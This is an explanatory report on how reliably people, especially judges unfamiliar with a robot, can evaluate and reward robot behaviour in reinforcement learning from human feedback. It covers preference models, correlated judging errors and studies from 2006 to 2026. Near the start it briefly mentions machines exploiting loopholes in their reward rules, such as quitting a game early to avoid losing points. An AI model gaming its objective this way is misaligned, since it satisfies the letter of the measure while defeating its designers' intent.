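# How reliably people can judge and reward robots on unfamiliar tasks

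## How people train robots by judging what they do

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people watch a machine and judge how well it behaves, and the machine changes its behaviour to earn better judgements. Most people know the method from chatbots, whose developers use it to tune the answers, but researchers have also used it for some two decades to train real and simulated robots. A person who cannot program a robot arm, and perhaps cannot steer one, can still watch it put a cup away and judge whether it did so well. Researchers disagree about how far to trust that judgement when the person knows little about the robot.

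This report uses "judge" for the person who gives the feedback, whom papers call a labeller, trainer, teacher or annotator. The judge gives evaluative feedback, which indicates how good the behaviour was but not how to improve it.

### The training loop

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a rule in advance that scores behaviour, and the machine learns by trial and error what scores well. Such a rule is hard to write for household work. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) uses the household robot as an example of this difficulty and lists machines that found loopholes in their designers' rules, such as quitting a game early to avoid losing points. Reinforcement learning from human feedback replaces the written rule with people's judgements of what the machine does.

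Suppose a family's robot moves mugs from the kitchen table to an open shelf. At each moment, the robot chooses an action based on its situation, such as where its arm and the mugs are. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose. A reward function is a rule that gives each step a number, such as +2 when a mug comes to rest on the shelf and −0.5 whenever a mug knocks against something. Training adjusts the policy to make the total reward as large as possible. The value of an action is the total reward the robot can expect from that action onwards if it then keeps to its policy. Closing the gripper round a mug earns no reward itself, but it has a high value because the robot can't put a mug on the shelf without doing it.

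The family does not know these numbers and could not write them down. In the most common form of the loop, as Kaufmann and colleagues describe it, the robot works for a while under its current policy and records what it does. Software picks short segments of this record and shows them to the judge, who answers a question about them. The software uses the answers to fit a reward model, usually a neural network, which estimates the reward function the judge seems to have in mind. The robot trains against this model for far more steps than anyone could watch. The software then picks segments of the robot's new behaviour for the judge, and the loop repeats.

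Using a model of people's judgments saves them a great deal of labour. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) report in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* that a well-known 2017 system needed feedback on as little as 1% of the machine's actions. But if a person judges a clip wrongly, the model carries the mistake over to every situation that looks similar.

Some systems skip the reward model and let each judgement change the policy directly. Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020) simulated this in *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*. Their simulated robot keeps a number for every pairing of situation and action. Approval adds 0.1 to the number, disapproval subtracts 0.1, and the robot favours actions with high numbers. They also tried a closely related method on a real robot, a two-armed Baxter that sorted objects into plain and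 patterned while a camera picked up the teacher's nods and shakes of the head. When the robot had 72 possible situations to tell apart, it learned the task within 36 minutes from nods and shakes alone. When its description of the objects also included colour and size, which made 864 situations, an hour was not enough. The teacher in every session was the paper's first author, who knew the task, the robot and the algorithm about as well as anyone could.

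Live feedback also arrives late, because people take a moment to react and by then the robot has moved on to something else. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) reports that human feedback could harm learning when existing algorithms treated it as instantaneous.

### Thumbs, scores and choices

The simplest signal is binary, a thumbs up or a thumbs down. *DQN-TAMER* argues for it because finer scores require a person to understand the task well and rate behaviour objectively, whereas an ordinary observer can say "good" or "bad" as well as an expert. The paper takes this last claim, a key point in the dispute about untrained judges, from earlier work.

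A score carries more information than a comparison. In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), for instance, people watch one short video segment at a time and rate how good the performance is. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes numerical scores as more expressive than comparisons but often poorly calibrated, more likely to differ between annotators, and sensitive to the order in which people see the examples.

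The third option is to choose the better of two segments, which produces a preference label. The person can judge the segments against each other, whereas someone scoring a single segment has to supply their own standard and may base it on the robot's recent performance. Kaufmann and colleagues regard comparisons as generally easier to give than ratings and less prone to bias. However, each label provides at most one bit of information, and a model fitted to so little information can attribute the preference to the wrong feature of the behaviour.

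People can also use a slider to show how much better one clip is than another, a method between scoring clips and choosing the better one. In the user studies of *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), reward functions fitted to ten slider answers predicted people's further answers better than those fitted to ten simpler choices. The further answers also came from the slider, which may have somewhat favored the functions fitted to slider answers.

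Demonstrations and corrections require a different skill from judging. A person demonstrates a task by steering the robot's arm or doing the job by hand. To correct a robot, a person has to imagine what it should have done instead and then show or describe it. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a household robot to distinguish evaluation from instruction. Telling the robot that you did not like the way it cleaned the furniture is evaluation, while telling it to use a different cleaner is instruction.

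Evaluation has an advantage when the person cannot do the task. Zhang and colleagues point out that the trainer doesn't need to be good at the task and only has to judge the behaviour accurately. They cite an experiment in which a machine trained on such feedback outperformed its trainers. But someone who has never seen the robot before can press a button without any grounds for doing so, and the software cannot detect this from the press.

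### From two clips to a reward function

To learn from preference labels, the software needs an assumption about how people produce them. The standard assumption starts from the partial return, the sum of the rewards earned within a segment. (Many systems count later rewards for slightly less; the example leaves that out.) If $R(A)$ and $R(B)$ are the partial returns of two segments, the probability that a judge prefers A is

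$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(R(B) - R(A)\right)}.$$

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, which comes from a 1952 paper. For example, a judge might compare two clips of the mug robot. In clip A, the robot puts a mug on the shelf but knocks a plate on the way, so the partial return is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. In clip B, the robot carries a mug smoothly towards the shelf, but the clip ends with the mug still in the air, so the partial return is 0. The gap is 1.5, so the model gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1.5})$, or about 0.82, that the judge picks A. The probability would be 0.5 if the returns were equal and about 0.95 if the gap were 3.

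Training reverses this calculation. The software starts with the known labels and searches for rewards that make them as probable as possible. It commonly does this by minimizing a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the judge's actual answer. With the numbers above, the penalty is 0.20 if the judge picks A and 1.70 if the judge picks B. The fitting procedure adjusts the rewards to reduce this penalty.

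The formula uses only the difference between the two returns, so the labels cannot determine the rewards' absolute values. The size of that difference also measures how consistent the judge is. Multiplying every reward by three raises the probability for the same pair of clips from 0.82 to 0.99, but does not change the ranking of behaviour.

The formula allows for a judge who sometimes chooses the clip with the lower return, more often when the two returns are close but never more than half the time. It doesn't account for a judge who reliably prefers the worse clip. If a judge does this, the software treats that clip as the better one and adjusts the rewards to match.

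Many people would prefer clip B to clip A because they would expect the robot to set the mug down without a knock. The partial return does not account for this expectation because it counts only what happens in the clip. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) belongs to a line of work that replaces the partial return with regret, a measure of how far the choices in a segment fall short of the best possible ones, and makes regret depend on what the judge believes the robot can do.

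### What a judge may not know

"Unfamiliar" covers several gaps in knowledge, and a person can have one without the others.

A judge may not know the task. The visitor watching the mug robot, for example, does not know that the family keeps the hand-painted mugs on the lower shelf or that the handles should face outwards. Metz and colleagues distinguish work that much of the population can assess from work that requires scarce expertise, and they recommend collecting feedback from experts for the latter. Much of the population can assess most of the work of clearing mugs, but few people know the details of a particular household.

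A judge may also know exactly where the mugs go but not know the robot's body. The arm may have an extra joint, so that its natural path to the shelf looks roundabout, or its gripper may have no sense of touch, so that a grasp that looks firm is about to slip. Zhang and colleagues note that when a robot has many joints and a non-human shape, people find it hard to tell whether a single action in a single situation is good. They therefore favor asking for preferences between longer stretches of behavior, where the outcome is visible, which helps when the clip includes the outcome.

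The remaining gap concerns what the software does with feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) had 18 people teach Sophie, a simulated robot in a kitchen video game, to bake a cake. Players dragged the mouse to send a message anywhere from −1 to +1, and could click on an object to make the message about that object. The instructions described all these messages as feedback, and the algorithm treated each one as a judgment of the kitchen's current state. But 15 of the 18 players rewarded an empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf, which makes sense only as a hint to pick it up next. On average, 69.8% of rewards were positive, and most players gave mostly positive rewards even in the first quarter of the session, well before Sophie was doing much right. Several said in interviews that they thought she would learn better from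 praise. The researchers had expected feedback to decline, but it became more frequent, which they attributed to players realising that their messages were having an effect.

These players had some experience with machine learning (they rated it 3.7 out of 7 on average), and the clickable objects may have encouraged them to give hints. Still, the misunderstanding was clear, since the algorithm processed a message that meant "use that bowl" as approval of standing by the shelf. Seventeen of the 18 players succeeded in teaching the task.

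### What "reliable" can mean

Whether Sophie's teachers were reliable depends on which of several properties we mean by reliability. They meant their signals differently from how the algorithm used them, but the robot still learned.

Klaus Krippendorff, a methodologist who works on the systematic coding of texts, distinguishes three kinds of reliability. *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti* describes stability as a coder's agreement with their own earlier work, replicability as agreement between coders who work independently, and accuracy as agreement with a trusted standard. Krippendorff ranks them in that order, from weakest to strongest. To run the corresponding checks on people who judge robots, an experimenter can show one person the same two clips on Monday and again on Friday, show the clips to other people, or compare everyone's answers with a reward function fixed beforehand.

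The last check is the most informative but the least often available. A family judges whether a robot has tidied the kitchen because it has no reward function for tidiness, so it has nothing to check its judgements against. Krippendorff describes the same problem with texts and settles on agreement between coders as the practical measure. He also warns that agreement can rise without making the data more replicable, when coders know each other, discuss the hard cases, or receive thorough training that nobody documents. In experiments with simulated robots, researchers can compare human feedback with the true reward, because the simulator can hold it. Much of what they know about the correctness of human feedback comes from such experiments.

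Engineers also care whether labels are useful for training, meaning that a robot trained on them behaves better. Correct labels are not always useful. Metz and colleagues treat informativeness as a separate quality from precision (little random scatter) and unbiasedness (little systematic error). If a judge correctly prefers a mug on the shelf to a broken mug on the floor for the fiftieth time, the robot learns nothing from that label. Labels with a fair number of mistakes can still train a good policy, but how many mistakes are tolerable depends a good deal on whether the mistakes are correlated.

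### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Suppose five judges each pick the better of two clips 70% of the time, and suppose their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are right, and the chance of that is

$$10(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + 5(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 \approx 0.84.$$

Larger groups of judges do even better. In his jury theorem, published in 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if voters are independent and each is more often right than wrong, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as the group grows.

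Independence is difficult to achieve because judges who never speak to each other can still be influenced by the same things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* singles out the assumption that such judges are independent as a mistake. Shared evidence or assumptions can make one voter's error more likely when another voter errs. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that Condorcet's result requires that no common cause lie between the facts and all the votes. Evidence is such a cause in a courtroom. For people judging robots, the common causes are their general assumptions about robots and the video clip, which is shot from one angle and doesn't show the forces in the gripper.

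Suppose that one pair of clips in five shows a grasp that looks clumsy but is actually the secure one, and that almost everybody takes it for a fault. Each judge is right only 10% of the time on those pairs and 85% of the time on the rest, so each still scores 70% overall, as before. But the majority of five is now right about 78% of the time instead of 84%. Adding more judges cannot raise that above 80%, because the majority of a larger group is even more likely to be wrong on the deceptive pairs. If all the errors came from a single belief that everyone held, the majority would be right 70% of the time however many people voted. Asking one person the same question repeatedly has the same limit, because it averages out lapses of attention but doesn't change the person's beliefs.

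Najar and colleagues measured how independent errors affect training. They replaced the human teacher with a synthetic labeller, a program that gave positive feedback for correct actions and negative feedback for the rest, and then flipped a fixed share of its signals at random. The table shows how many steps it took for 99% of 1,000 simulated runs to learn the task from binary feedback alone.

| Share of feedback that was wrong | Object sorting | Maze |
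|---|---|---|
| 0% | 503 | 393 |
| 10% | 892 | 871 |
| 30% | 4,065 | 5,681 |
| 50% | never learned | never learned |

When 50% of judgements are wrong, the robot cannot learn, because a thumbs up is as likely to follow a bad action as a good one and so carries no information, however many the robot receives. Below that error rate the robot still learns, but learning slows steeply as errors increase. A binary signal conveys one bit per judgement if it is always right, about 0.53 bits if it is wrong 10% of the time, and only 0.12 bits if it is wrong 30% of the time. The slowdowns in the sorting task, a little under twofold at 10% and about eightfold at 30%, are roughly what these figures imply. Learning slowed more in the maze.

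The simulated errors could occur at any point in the task, so longer training could make up for them. A person's errors may all occur at the same point. For example, a judge might assess every movement of the mug robot correctly except the last, where they reward a quick release because they do not know that the gripper opens slightly too high. If clearing a mug takes ten movements, this judge is wrong 10% of the time. In the simulations, that error rate roughly doubled the training the robots needed but did no other harm. With this judge, however, the mug robot will perform nine movements well and then drop the mug, no matter how long it trains.

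## The view that people can judge a robot they do not know

Researchers who trust untrained judges start from cases where the result is easy to see. A person can tell whether a mug is upright without knowing the robot arm's joint limits. The judge who rewards the mug robot's quick release would probably not make that mistake if asked, a moment later, whether the mug was upright.

They argue that a person can recognise a good result without knowing how to produce it. The robot can find a workable path and grip by trial and error. The judge only needs to know where the mug belongs, and the family knows this better than the robot's engineers do. Hiranaka, Hwang and colleagues, whose system is described below, compare the judge to a sports coach, who can give professional athletes useful feedback.

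The view also assumes, as Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) do in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, that people give good evaluations to good actions and bad evaluations to bad ones. They point out that if each signal were instead treated as an estimate of all the reward still to come, a person would have to track the whole future sequence and put a number on it, so that the penalty for causing a problem outweighed the later credit for cleaning it up. Few people could do that for a robot they know well, let alone a new one.

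### The 2017 demonstration

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted a method that non-experts could use to teach tasks they could recognise but not demonstrate. For example, nobody can easily demonstrate a gait for a body with one leg or four. The researchers built the training loop described in the previous section and tried it on eight simulated robotics tasks.

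For six of the tasks, the judges were contractors who were unfamiliar with the simulated robots and the algorithm. An author judged the other two, for lack of time. The contractors read one or two sentences about the task and then compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. They could choose a clip, call a tie or click "can't tell", and they averaged three to five seconds per pair. The instructions left them little discretion. For the one-legged Hopper, they were told to choose the clip in which the joint nearest the pointed end moved further to the right, with height as the tiebreaker. They were also told to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip".

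The researchers compared these labels with those of a synthetic labeller that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. With 700 labels per task, human feedback was between half as efficient and equally efficient, except on the four-legged Ant, where it did clearly better. This was apparently because the instructions asked for clips in which the robot stood upright, which guided learning better than the benchmark's own bonus for staying upright. The human results come from a single training run per task, while the synthetic results are averaged over five.

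The best-known result is a backflip, for which nobody had a reward function and it is not obvious how to write one. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated robot called Hopper could flip, land upright and do it again. Another simulated robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. The researchers judged the robots themselves, so the backflip is good evidence that recognising a behaviour is easier than producing it, but it does not show whether people can judge a robot they do not know.

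Strangers had more trouble with Atari video games. Human labels often worked only about as well as a set of synthetic labels 40% smaller, and on one game, Qbert, the machine never learned to beat the first level from human feedback. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of Qbert are confusing. They had asked the contractors to play each game for five minutes before judging it, because someone who has never played a game often cannot tell from a short clip what it is about. In both sets of experiments, the judges had some help understanding the task, although they did not know the machine.

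### People against a program that always wins

Cederborg and colleagues asked 26 volunteers to judge moves in Pac-Man, a maze game in which the player eats pellets and avoids a ghost. The volunteers played for five minutes and practised judging on one video. They then watched recorded games and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. A synthetic labeller rated the same moves. It used a policy that always won, and marked a move correct only if that policy would have made it.

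The learning program combined this feedback with its own trial and error. For each situation and action it counted approvals minus disapprovals, $\Delta$, and worked out the probability that the action was good:

$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}.$$

Here $C$ is the chance that any one judgement is right, which the researchers set at 0.7. One approval gives a probability of 0.7, two give about 0.84, and an equal number of approvals and disapprovals gives 0.5. The program then multiplied this probability by its own estimate of how promising the action was and used the result to choose its moves.

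Over 1,000 games of learning, the program's average score on one board was 426 without feedback, 444 with the synthetic labeller and 462 with the volunteers. On another board, the averages were 354, 372 and 413. The researchers had expected the synthetic labeller to produce the highest scores. They found that it had marked good moves as bad because those moves belonged to a different way of winning. The volunteers approved of several ways of winning, so they did not discourage the program from exploring them.

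This supports the view on a point that matters for robots, since there are usually many good ways to carry a mug. It doesn't show that people judge better than a fully informed program. A program with the value of every move would have approved all the winning ones, and the one used here also gave no feedback on situations its own policy had never encountered. Pac-Man is also an easy case for human judges, because the whole board is visible and the player has no hidden physical limits.

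The volunteers' advantage also depended on their instructions. They gave no feedback on about 30% of moves, and when the researchers told half of them that the program would take silence as approval, the scores fell to 447 and 371, about the level of the synthetic labeller. The videos were the same except that they were mirrored.

### Letting the crowd choose where to explore

If untrained judges make mistakes, a designer can limit which parts of the system those mistakes affect. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) keeps human feedback out of the part that learns how to move.

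The robot starts with a goal, described as a situation to reach, such as a kitchen with the microwave open. It records every situation it has been in. From time to time, a person sees two of these situations and picks the one closer to the goal. The software fits a Bradley–Terry model to these choices to estimate each situation's distance $d$ from the goal. The robot then picks an earlier situation with probability proportional to $e^{-\alpha d}$, returns to it, and tries random movements from there. It adds any new situations to the record, and the cycle repeats.

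The setting $\alpha$ controls how much weight the robot gives its judges' estimates. Suppose it can choose between two situations with estimated distances of 1 and 3. If $\alpha$ is 1, it returns to the nearer one about 7.4 times as often as to the farther one. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, it does so only about 1.2 times as often, so it explores almost evenly.

The policy learns separately, from the record of the robot's own movements. If a series of movements took the arm from one place to another, the software stores it as a correct example of how to reach the second place, whether or not anyone wanted the arm there. A wrong answer from a judge therefore wastes the robot's time by sending it to explore in an unhelpful place, but doesn't teach it a wrong movement. When the researchers added large amounts of noise to the feedback, the robot took longer but still found a solution.

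They then tried the method with 109 people in 13 countries, who helped a simulated arm to open a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet. Most spent about two minutes on it, and they could click "I don't know". Their 2,678 labels trained the arm better than the synthetic labels did, and better than 1,670 labels from four people, although the second comparison mixes the effect of more judges with the effect of more labels. The participants were acquaintances of the researchers' collaborators rather than a random sample, and nearly three quarters had a college degree. They did not need to know the robot, but all of them received a video of the arm doing the task successfully, so they knew what success looked like.

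The method also worked on a real arm, which learned to pick up and place objects from about 130 labels and to draw the letter U from 150. One person gave all the labels for each task, and the arm started from five demonstrations. However, the judge can only indicate what is "closer to the goal", which covers where the mug is but not whether the robot knocked a plate on the way.

### Approving a movement before the robot makes it

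In *Primitive Skill-based Robot Learning from Human Evaluative Feedback*, Hiranaka, Hwang and colleagues (2023) present SEED, a system that gives the robot a small set of ready-made skills: reach, pick, place, push and open the gripper. The robot has to learn which skill to use next and where to use it, and a person judges those choices.

At each step the robot chooses a skill and a location, and the software draws the choice on a camera image of the workspace. A red dot marks the location and a green bar shows the angle of the gripper. The person presses a key to rate the choice good or bad. If, for example, the robot proposes to pick up a broom and the dot is nowhere near the handle, the person rejects the proposal and the arm stays still. If the person approves, the arm carries out the skill. In both cases the software stores the answer, trains a network to predict such answers, and adjusts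 the policy towards choices that the network predicts people will approve.

SEED asks people to judge whole skills, which is much easier because one skill replaces about 100 of the small movements that people find hard to judge one at a time. It learned three real tasks: sweeping a toy into a dustpan, putting a toy away in a drawer and assembling a hot dog. With the same amount of human feedback, a method that asked for a judgement on every small step never completed any of them.

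SEED also made training safer. In the sweeping task, 1.1% of decisions led to damage, an emergency stop or a failure that someone had to reset by hand, compared with 8.5% for a method that used the same skills but no human feedback. In the hot dog task, the rates were 0.5% and 3.5%.

The judges can ignore joint limits because engineers have already dealt with them. Hiranaka and colleagues require the skills to be robust in any situation that comes up during the task, so a dot in the right place usually means a successful pick. The real-robot evidence about judges is also limited. One person trained the robot on each task twice, and the second attempt went much better than the first. The researchers attribute this to the trainer learning to give better feedback, which would mean that even this simple job takes some practice.

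### What untrained users do when they cannot help

In *Correct Me if I am Wrong*, Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when a user sees a robot going wrong but finds it too difficult to take over and correct it. Twelve people trained a simulated arm with a gamepad after practising steering it for five minutes. In the full system, called CEILing, they could steer the arm back on course or press a button to mark its behaviour as bad. The robot learned by imitating the corrections and its own unmarked behaviour, giving the corrections extra weight. It ignored behaviour marked as bad.

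The users pressed the button when they could not correct the arm because the gripper had twisted into an awkward angle, the object was out of reach, or they were tired or distracted. All of them said the button helped, and it helped the less proficient users most. This fits the view, since people could still recognise a failure when they could not correct it.

The table shows how often the trained robots succeeded, in per cent. Every method started from the same ten demonstrations.

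| Task | Demonstrations only | Plus good/bad feedback | Plus corrections | CEILing (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a microwave | 78 | 81 | 88 | 92 |
| Push a button | 25 | 41 | 92 | 94 |
| Take the lid off a pan | 28 | 42 | 80 | 91 |
| Unplug a charger | 20 | 32 | 81 | 90 |

Good/bad feedback helped when users also gave corrections, but it worked poorly in place of them. Chisari and colleagues attribute the poor results to slightly mistimed button presses and to the mediocre behaviour that users let through. The learning method must also have contributed, because the robot could only copy behaviour that it had already produced and that users had not rejected. It could not learn from a rejection what to do instead. A robot that learns by trial and error can use a rejection to look for something better, but it needs many more attempts than the 100 that these users supervised.

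### Success labels in current robot training

Developers of the newest robots combine human judgements with long practice by the robot. Many of these robots run on vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Engineers first train these models on demonstrations. In some cases, they then train them on the robot's own attempts, rewarding each attempt according to a person's judgement of it.

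Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, used this method at the company Physical Intelligence to teach a two-armed robot to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. Each attempt gets one label, success or failure. The software turns the label into a reward of −1 for every step, 0 at the end of a success and a large penalty at the end of a failure. A successful fold that takes 2,000 steps therefore scores higher than one that takes 3,000, although both have the same label. A second network learns to predict from the camera images how many steps remain before success, and the software treats a movement as good if it lowers that number by enough. The software can therefore judge each movement from a single label for several minutes of work. On some of the hardest tasks, the full method more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

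Besides the human labels, the training used corrections from expert operators, who watched some of the attempts and took control to fix mistakes. The software counted everything they did as good. On its website, Physical Intelligence calls this coaching and leaves it to experts, while the reinforcement learning works from the overall outcome. This division matches the view's distinction, since skilled people do the part that requires producing good behaviour.

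A later system from the same company relies even more heavily on success labels. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) trained a robot on fine work such as driving a small screw and plugging in an Ethernet cable. A human supervisor ended each attempt by labeling it a success (1) or a failure (0), and the robot received no other reward. Training took 400 to 1,000 attempts per task. On the hardest part of the screw task, the success rate rose from 20% to 65%.

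These labels came from someone working with the robot, who also decided when the learning policy should take over from the original model and could steer the arm when necessary. The results show how much a robot can learn from one yes or no per attempt, but not whether someone unfamiliar with the robot could provide that label. Such a person could probably judge whether a cable is plugged in.

Some developers no longer ask people for this judgment. Xu and colleagues suggest that a reward model could replace their supervisor, and *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that estimates progress from the robot's visual input. Training with this model raised the success rate on four real-world tasks from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts, though people still guided the robot's exploration.

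### What the view takes for granted

All these successes depend on a result that the judge can see. In their robot experiments, Christiano and colleagues removed the original benchmarks' penalty for large motor forces because a person watching a clip cannot see force. Their comparison of human and synthetic labels therefore covers only the visible part of the task. A judge would approve equally of a real arm that strains its motors to lift a mug and one that lifts it easily. A judge can also misread a clip, as when a simulated gripper hovered between the camera and an object and appeared to grasp it.

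The view also assumes that the robot can repeat what the judge praised. Suppose the mug robot can flick a mug onto the shelf, which works three times in ten, or place it slowly, which works nine times in ten. If someone labels every finished attempt as a success or failure, training will favour the slow placement, even if that person doesn't know which method is more reliable. But if the judge sees only clips that last a second or two and end before the mug lands, they have to guess how a fast, confident-looking movement and a slow one will each turn out.

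The designs above differ in how much harm such a guess can do. In the system of Torne and colleagues, the robot has to get back to the favoured situation by itself, so praise for something it cannot repeat only wastes time. A guess can do more harm in SEED, because the person approves a pick before the arm attempts it. If the person approves a dot on the broom handle but the gripper cannot hold the broom at that angle, the software still stores the approval and trains the robot to make the same choice again.

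Finally, the software in several of these systems treats a judge's mistakes as independent of one another. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a judge answers at random 10% of the time, whichever clips are shown. Cederborg and colleagues assumed that each judgement has a separate 30% chance of being wrong, though they acknowledged that a person who misjudges a move once may well do so again. After five approvals of the same action, their formula gives a 0.986 probability that the action is good. If all five approvals came from one mistaken belief about the robot, the true probability is no higher than it was after the first.

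## The view that judges must know what the robot can do

A judge who knows exactly what a family wants can still reward its mug robot for the wrong action if the judge doesn't know what the robot can do. For example, a judge might well approve when the robot picks up two mugs at once, because a person clearing a table would do the same. But if the robot's gripper can only open all the way, the robot will drop both mugs when it tries to put down just one. Picking up two mugs is a good action only if the robot can also carry out the steps that follow.

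In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (first released in 2025, published in a journal in 2026), Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues argue that people's preferences between clips depend partly on what they believe the robot can do, and that training suffers when those beliefs are wrong. If they are right, a judge needs to know the robot as well as the task, or at least hold beliefs about the robot that lead to the right answers.

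### Judging choices instead of results

The theory starts from regret, which Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed as a replacement for partial return in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). They describe a task in which the robot loses one point for every step until it reaches its goal. In one two-step clip the robot heads for the goal, and in another it heads away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so a model based on partial return predicts that judges will have no preference. Knox and colleagues expect most people to prefer the first clip.

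Regret captures the difference by looking at the robot's choices. Let $V^*(s)$ be the most reward that any policy could expect to collect from situation $s$ onwards. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the reward to expect if the robot takes action $a$ in that situation and acts as well as possible from then on. The regret of a segment $\sigma$ adds up what each choice gave away:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

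A segment has zero regret if every choice in it is the best possible, and any worse choice adds to the total. The preference model is the same Bradley–Terry formula as before, except that the judge tends to pick the segment with lower regret.

When nothing in the task is random, the sum simplifies to the value of the starting situation, minus the partial return, minus the value of the final situation. If both of the earlier clips of the mug robot begin with the same mug on the table, a perfect robot would earn 2 from there. Clip A ends with the mug on the shelf after one knock, so the robot has earned 1.5 and can earn nothing more, and the clip's regret is 0.5. In clip B, the robot has earned nothing when the clip stops, but a perfect robot could still earn the full 2 from that position, so the clip's regret is 0. Regret therefore gives a probability of 0.38 that the judge picks A, compared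 with 0.82 under partial return.

Knox and colleagues tested the regret and partial return models on preferences they collected from people in a simple simulated world. The regret model predicted the preferences better, and the reward functions fitted with it produced policies that suited people better. It also separates good decisions from good luck. Buying a lottery ticket is a poor choice even when the ticket wins, and it scores poorly under the regret model but well under partial return because of the prize.

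Knox and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of the model, which is that it assumes judges can tell the best choices from worse ones. This will be less true where judges have less expertise. To see that clip B is flawless, the judge has to know what the robot could do next.

### The robot the judge has in mind

In the regret formula, $V^*$ and $Q^*$ describe a robot that does everything as well as possible from here on. A judge has no access to those values and has to imagine how the robot will carry on. Dandekar and colleagues therefore replace the perfect robot with the one the judge imagines. Write $V^b$ and $Q^b$ for the values under the judge's belief $b$ about the robot's abilities. The probability that the judge prefers segment $\sigma_1$ to segment $\sigma_2$ becomes

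$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(\text{regret}_b(\sigma_1) - \text{regret}_b(\sigma_2)\right)},$$

where

$$\text{regret}_b(\sigma) = \sum_t \left[V^b(s_t) - Q^b(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

Two people who want the same thing can now disagree about the same clips. Suppose a judge thinks the mug robot is clumsy and expects it to knock three other mugs while setting this one down. Each knock subtracts 0.5, so the end of clip B is worth 0.5 to this judge instead of 2. In clip A, the robot has already earned 1.5. The judge picks A with probability 0.73, while someone who imagines a perfect robot picks A with probability 0.38.

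Dandekar and colleagues illustrate the danger with a choice between a safe action and a risky one. Suppose the risky action earns +1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails, and the safe action always earns 0. A judge who expects the robot to succeed 90% of the time values the risky action at 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8. If the robot actually succeeds 40% of the time, the action is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. The table shows how often judges with different beliefs would choose the risky action.

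| Success rate the judge expects | Value the judge gives the risky action | Chance of preferring it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.8 | 0.69 |
| 55% | +0.1 | 0.52 |
| 40% (true) | −0.2 | 0.45 |
| 10% | −0.8 | 0.31 |

If judges who expect 90% success give 1,000 labels, about 690 will favour the risky action. The software will then fit a higher reward to that action, and the robot will learn to take it, losing 0.2 on average each time. The judges' preferences are fairly weak here because the rewards are small. If the rewards were five times as large, a judge who expects 90% success would pick the risky action 98% of the time, and one who knows the true rate would pick it 27% of the time.

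A judge whose belief about the robot's success rate is far from the truth can still train it correctly, as long as the belief ranks the actions in the right order. Here the ranking changes at 50%, so the judge who expects 10% success correctly prefers the safe action, while the judge who expects 55% does not, even though 55% is closer to the true rate.

Underrating a robot can be worse than overrating it. Suppose the robot can succeed 90% of the time but the judge expects 40%. The robot learns to play safe and loses 0.8 each time, four times the loss caused by the overconfident judge.

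It also matters whether the judge has in mind the robot in the clip or the one that training will produce. Early in training, the mug robot may fail at most of its attempts to place a mug on a crowded shelf, although with practice it would seldom fail. A judge whose labels accurately reflect the robot's current ability will steer it towards emptier shelves, and it will never get that practice. Dandekar and colleagues therefore define the ideal belief as the one whose labels lead to the best trained policy. Their advice to show judges the robot's current policy guards against overconfidence, but early in training it could make judges too pessimistic about what the robot can learn.

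The judge's belief drops out of the formula in one case. If nothing is random, and both clips begin in the same situation and run until the task is over, the judge has no future to predict, and the regret model gives the same result as partial return. This partly reconciles the theory with the successes of untrained judges, because a person who labels a finished attempt as a success or a failure needs no opinion about what the robot will do next.

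### How much a wrong belief can cost

Dandekar and colleagues call the gap between a judge's belief and the ideal belief the agent-labeller disagreement, and they derive a limit on the damage it can do. If the judge misvalues an action by $\delta$, then the trained policy falls short of the best policy the robot could have learned by at most

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number below 1. A reward one step ahead is multiplied by $\gamma$, a reward two steps ahead by $\gamma^2$, and so on, so later rewards count for less.

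To sketch the proof, suppose action A is the best in some situation and the judge overrates action B by $\delta$. The judge will rank B above A only if A is better by at most $\delta$, so the robot loses at most $\delta$ each time it takes B in this situation. In the worst case, it faces the same choice at every step, and the discounted losses add up to $\delta + \gamma\delta + \gamma^2\delta + \dots$, which equals $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. The same reasoning works if the judge underrates A.

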